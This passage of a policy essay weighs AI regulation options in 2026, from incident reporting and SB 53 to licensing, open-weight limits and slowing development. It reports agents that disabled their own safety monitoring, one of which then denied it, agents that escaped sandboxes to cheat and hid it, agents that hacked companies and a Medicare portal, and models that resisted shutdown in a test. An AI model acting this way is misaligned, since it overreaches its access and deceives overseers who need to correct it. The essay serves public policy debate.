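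The evidence would still have other biases even if every company were candid. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but find it harder to detect subtler prejudice, which often remains after training against the obvious kind. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Researchers' funding and priorities can also bias the evidence. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money, and a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more appeals to performance than to users' rights or ethical principles.

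Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify "drastic action". As head of research at British American Tobacco, S. J. Green helped the company deny the dangers of smoking. He later called the demand for scientific proof a formula for delay.

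These cases show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but they don't show that the demand is wrong. The danger also proved real in each case, and a fair test would include scares that came to nothing. The AI industry is less united than the tobacco industry was. LeCun, for example, complains that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic keep telling the public that AI could kill everyone. But companies that warn about AI in general may still keep quiet about their own failures.

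Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Because process rules produce the missing information, ignorance is a reason to adopt them now, even when it is a good reason to postpone a substantive rule.

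The first of their 15 goals is a government institute to study AI risks. Developers would register frontier models, including ones they never release. They would document each model's purpose and size, the risks it poses and their plans for reducing those risks. They would also document their security, their computing power and any procedure for shutting the model down. After release, they would monitor their models and report serious incidents, and they would have outsiders assess the risks. The public would get a redacted version of the documents, and courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors. The remaining two goals are labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. By the three researchers' count, the European Union fully met nine goals in February 2025, and Britain and the United States met one each.

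One worry is that paperwork requirements will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if they do, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer as long as the later rules follow from what the reports reveal.

Narayanan and 19 co-authors reached similar conclusions in *Science* in July 2025. They also bring up tobacco and fossil fuels, and they want policy to speed up the production of evidence. They recommend creating incentives to test models before release, requiring major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring for harm after release, and legally protecting outside researchers. They put more weight than Casper and colleagues do on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They are also warier of using a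 model's cost or computing power to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept these crude measures for process rules because the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork.

So one of the best-known critics of acting on speculative risks supports compulsory disclosure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, also recommends that governments set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. LeCun's rule against regulating research is harder to reconcile with such disclosure and reporting, because some of the 15 goals apply before anyone releases a product.

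### What the evidence of 2026 shows

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic review of the evidence on loss of control. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

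They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory. The strongest single study provided evidence against the risk, because its models mostly failed tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances and the ability to use it. They rated no study highly for realism. In one study, some of the 16 models threatened with shutdown acted to preserve themselves, but the scenario left harmful action as the only way to keep pursuing their goal.

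Three of the six authors list the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, among their affiliations. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both could have biased them towards finding danger, which makes their modest verdict more credible. Stricter marking would have left only strategic deception weakly plausible, while more generous marking would have made both strategic deception and agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, "highly plausible".

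The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so its finding on situational awareness may already be out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes the tests less reliable. They still concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control.

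Better evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly. A fully realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would involve giving it the opportunity to do so. A government that insists on high-quality evidence of the most dangerous abilities could therefore wait forever, even if the abilities exist.

The incidents at OpenAI are less artificial. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not find out until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two recent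 cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

LeCun and Bengio disagree about what such incidents mean. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, said that agents had acted "against instructions", escaping confinement to cheat on their tasks and altering their answers to hide it. LeCun says they did as they were told. Both can be partly right, since an agent can pursue its assigned task by means its developers had forbidden. Flawed sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried or why one of them later gave a false account. If LeCun is right that better engineering would prevent such incidents, they should stop once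 companies fix their sandboxes.

The incidents also count against regulating only applications. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. A rule covering only products on sale would not have covered these incidents. But the known damage was limited, and none of these cases left an AI running that people could not bring back under control. The incidents show that agents will sometimes break rules and conceal it, but they are not strong evidence that agents could defeat a determined effort to stop them.

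A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a better idea of how quickly dangerous abilities can grow. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The models had some advantages, since nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Breaking into one undefended company is also far from causing mass death. But models went from beating the easy network to beating the hardest one in about eight months, a third of the time Transformer allows for passing a law.

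The evidence on biology is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports the view that practical skill remains a barrier even when a model can supply expert information. The trial does not rule out a small effect, and it did not test trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

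There is now quite a lot of concrete evidence of danger from hacking and poorly confined agents, much less about biological weapons, and none that an existing system could cause extinction. On LeCun's own terms, this evidence is enough to justify security standards for companies that run powerful agents, but not a general halt.

### Harms that have already happened

Some people want strict regulation for reasons other than future catastrophes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of large language models, but he thinks their unreliability is a reason to regulate them because millions of people use them anyway. Testifying to the US Senate in May 2023, he called for a safety review before wide release, similar to the approval of new medicines.

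Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, starts from harms that researchers can measure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Gebru and three colleagues objected that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and holding them accountable for the results.

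The case for regulating AI's existing harms doesn't depend on any risk of extinction. People already use AI to commit fraud and make fake sexual images of real people, although Bengio and colleagues note that good data on how often this happens are scarce. Opponents can still argue that a given rule costs too much or won't work. Some also dispute the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Researchers can settle that disagreement by testing systems already in use.

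For the same reason, present harms can't justify every rule that people worried about catastrophe want. Checking a hiring system for bias would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. A duty to report serious incidents could cover both kinds of problem, and Gebru's supporters could back it without believing that AI will ever threaten humanity.

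## Which rules can be justified before the risk is known?

The lightest proposed rule is a duty to report incidents, which a legislature can repeal if it proves unnecessary, and the heaviest is a halt to development. If-then commitments, licences and limits on open-weight models fall between them, in that order. In general, each rule is harder to undo than the one before and does more harm if the danger is not real.

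### Disclosure and incident reporting

California tried a strict rule first and then a lighter one. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked them every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

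In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not demand proof of danger. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses.

He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report, the one that quoted the evidence dilemma to California's lawmakers, recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Companies would keep building models but disclose how they manage the risks, and outsiders could check their claims. The report also favoured whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. This shifted the argument from when the state should forbid a release to what the state needs to know.

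SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, enacted much of this advice. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law drops the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Its threshold for "catastrophic" is low, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and evidence about harms of that size is much easier to find than evidence about extinction.

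SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it can miss a dangerous small model just as SB 1047 could. But a company caught needlessly now only has to produce some documents. A more serious weakness is the definition of an incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so a company could argue that it need not report a similar case. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so that they don't learn only from crashes, and an AI law could require similar reports at little extra cost.

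Even a better definition would leave a gap. A company can publish a poor safety plan, follow it faithfully and break no law.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has funded much of the research on AI risk and later joined the AI company Anthropic, describes one way to fill that gap. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, along with the safeguards it would require. If a model gains that ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer delays the release or, if necessary, stops development.

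Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Testers might check for this by comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. If the model makes the difference, the developer would have to ensure, before releasing it, that users can't easily get such help from it, even with clever prompts, and that terrorists can't steal its parameters. The trial with 153 novices was close to the test this rule needs, and its result would not have triggered the safeguards for mid-2025 models.

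People who disagree about the odds can agree on a rule that requires safeguards only if tests show that a model needs them. If the safeguards cost 100 units and there is a 1% chance that any model ever needs them, the expected cost is 1 unit plus the cost of testing. LeCun, who doubts that language models will become that dangerous, should expect an even lower cost. The rule also saves time, because nobody has to draft a law after a test reveals the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow to act.

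However, a list of triggers covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and under deep uncertainty there may be others. Tests can also miss an ability, particularly now that models more often detect when they are being tested. If the company writes the commitment, runs the test and interprets the result, it can change its mind at each stage. A law could prevent that by fixing the trigger and having someone else run the test. But if no adequate safeguard exists, such a law would in effect be a ban.

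### Licensing

Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to release a model, or even to train one. An outsider then checks the model before it can hurt anyone, as happens with medicines and airliners. A draft bill that US senators were negotiating in September 2026 is a step towards licensing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

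Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He thinks they want licensing for the same reason. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Licensing is especially vulnerable to capture because the cost of a legal department could bankrupt a start-up but is minor for a giant company. Exempting small developers, as SB 53 largely does, reduces the problem. Ng's argument is a good reason to look closely at who writes the rules and who pays for them, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger.

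Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies without asking permission unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with most problems as they arise. Disclosure rules fit this principle fairly well, but licensing reverses it by requiring the developer to make the case for safety. Thierer's approach has worked well for websites and phone apps, where a mistake usually harms few people and programmers can fix it. It is much less convincing for a technology where the first serious mistake might be irreversible, and nobody knows whether frontier AI is such a technology.

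Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more precise test. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They say three things make an intervention extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harms that officials anticipate, not harms that anyone has demonstrated.
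- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but each additional mark means it needs a stronger justification. Licensing that Congress enacted after a full debate would have the first two marks but not the third. Voluntary testing before release would score low, and the two authors say it could give defenders time to prepare.

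They also worry that supporters of licensing might go on to require approval for every new model, or restrict where AI researchers may travel. The US government has overreached before. In the 1990s it used export controls against encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Supporters of licensing can address this worry by writing its limits into the law, with an expiry date.

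### Limits on open-weight models

The case for limiting open-weight models is that if-then commitments can't help once the models are released. The developer can't recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards with some further training.

An opposing consideration is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing tools. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, asks how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope, and only then looks for evidence of what open models add and whether the defences can adapt. For biological weapons, this means comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has a search engine and a library. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies and found that most had not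 made such a comparison.

Comparing a new open model with the one before it is right for a single release, but can mislead over a series of them. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the previous one. No single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Regulators should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022.

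Narayanan and Kapoor also object that limits don't delay the spread of AI for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet stopping their spread has still taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the gap between the best models and the publicly available ones at a few months at most. Advanced chips are something of a bottleneck, but they have not kept that gap from closing. To maintain the gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to the models that companies host.

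The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software that engineers could repair in three months, a three-month delay could prevent most of the harm. The same delay would do very little about a biological threat that takes ten years to prepare for. A short delay for testing and repairs is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent ban on open weights, and it keeps most of the benefits of openness.

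### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that dangerous abilities will spread anyway, so they want governments to invest in resilience. They point out that companies defeated the early internet worms by paying people who reported flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs, not by restricting access to computers. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

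That comparison was stronger in May than it is now. The older tools find flaws for a person to exploit, whereas the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested carried out the whole attack themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want the government to help such places test their defences with AI. In biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

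However, resilience needs public money and the cooperation of many agencies, whereas AI companies bear most of the cost of restrictions on them. The essay acknowledges that the government's record is "underwhelming". Its authors had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They warn that continued inaction may drive governments to more burdensome and less effective measures. People who oppose restrictions because they think resilience is better should therefore want it funded.

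Resilience also has a limit that money can't remove, because a society has to survive a disaster to recover from it. An engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. Some resilience measures work before the harm occurs. DNA screening is one, and patching computers would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument here is about people misusing AI. It gives much less reason to rely on resilience against an AI that has escaped human control and can adapt to the defences it meets.

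### Pausing or slowing down

Fear of losing control has moved some company leaders towards the most expensive option, slowing AI progress. Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time would have revealed little about the dangers of strong ones. But in September 2026 he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had started to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a devoted collective. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

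The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, especially China.

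Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani (2026) shows in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the industry as a whole was less united. OpenAI's Sam Altman said progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said each company should make its own models safe and already had reason to, since it could be liable for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, saw no need for new laws.

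Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that he is sincere but says his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. If the company's funders pay them well, they have a reason to please the company, and if they earn a fifth of what its engineers earn, they will soon apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can do this work because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

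The criticism of voluntary evaluators is convincing, and it supports requiring evaluators by law. The charge about motive is harder to sustain after Amodei's second essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, to limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and to pace frontier development generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and injured people to remain free to sue. A company seeking comfortable regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz worries instead that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, and that by racing ahead it makes its rivals race too.

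Anthropic has also accepted some delays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build better ones. These delays are short compared with the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

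The investor Marc Andreessen opposes even a slowdown. He wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Amodei takes the same loss seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. To weigh that loss against the danger, suppose a one-year slowdown delays treatments that would save a million people a year. With eight billion people alive, the slowdown prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If that chance is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate, the slowdown would have to remove about a thirtieth of it.

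That is a lower standard than Andreessen's language suggests, although the calculation leaves out every harm from a slowdown except the harm to medicine. It is harder to tell whether a slowdown would lower the risk at all, since less careful companies could catch up if only the careful ones slowed down. An agreement that covered every leading developer and that outsiders could verify would have a good chance of meeting the standard, but a promise by one company would not.

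### The law in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

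The United States has no comparable federal law. An agreement between Trump and six AI companies, reported in September, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A bipartisan bill on federal oversight of frontier models has been pending in House committees since July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 50 casualties and $1 billion (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Another House bill would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want action on AI's worst harms (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026).

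The government has already restricted a frontier model without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2, in public use by November, so the block did not keep the series off the market for long. The order was extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it fell on users who had done nothing wrong and came from the executive alone, with no public explanation that anyone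 could check.
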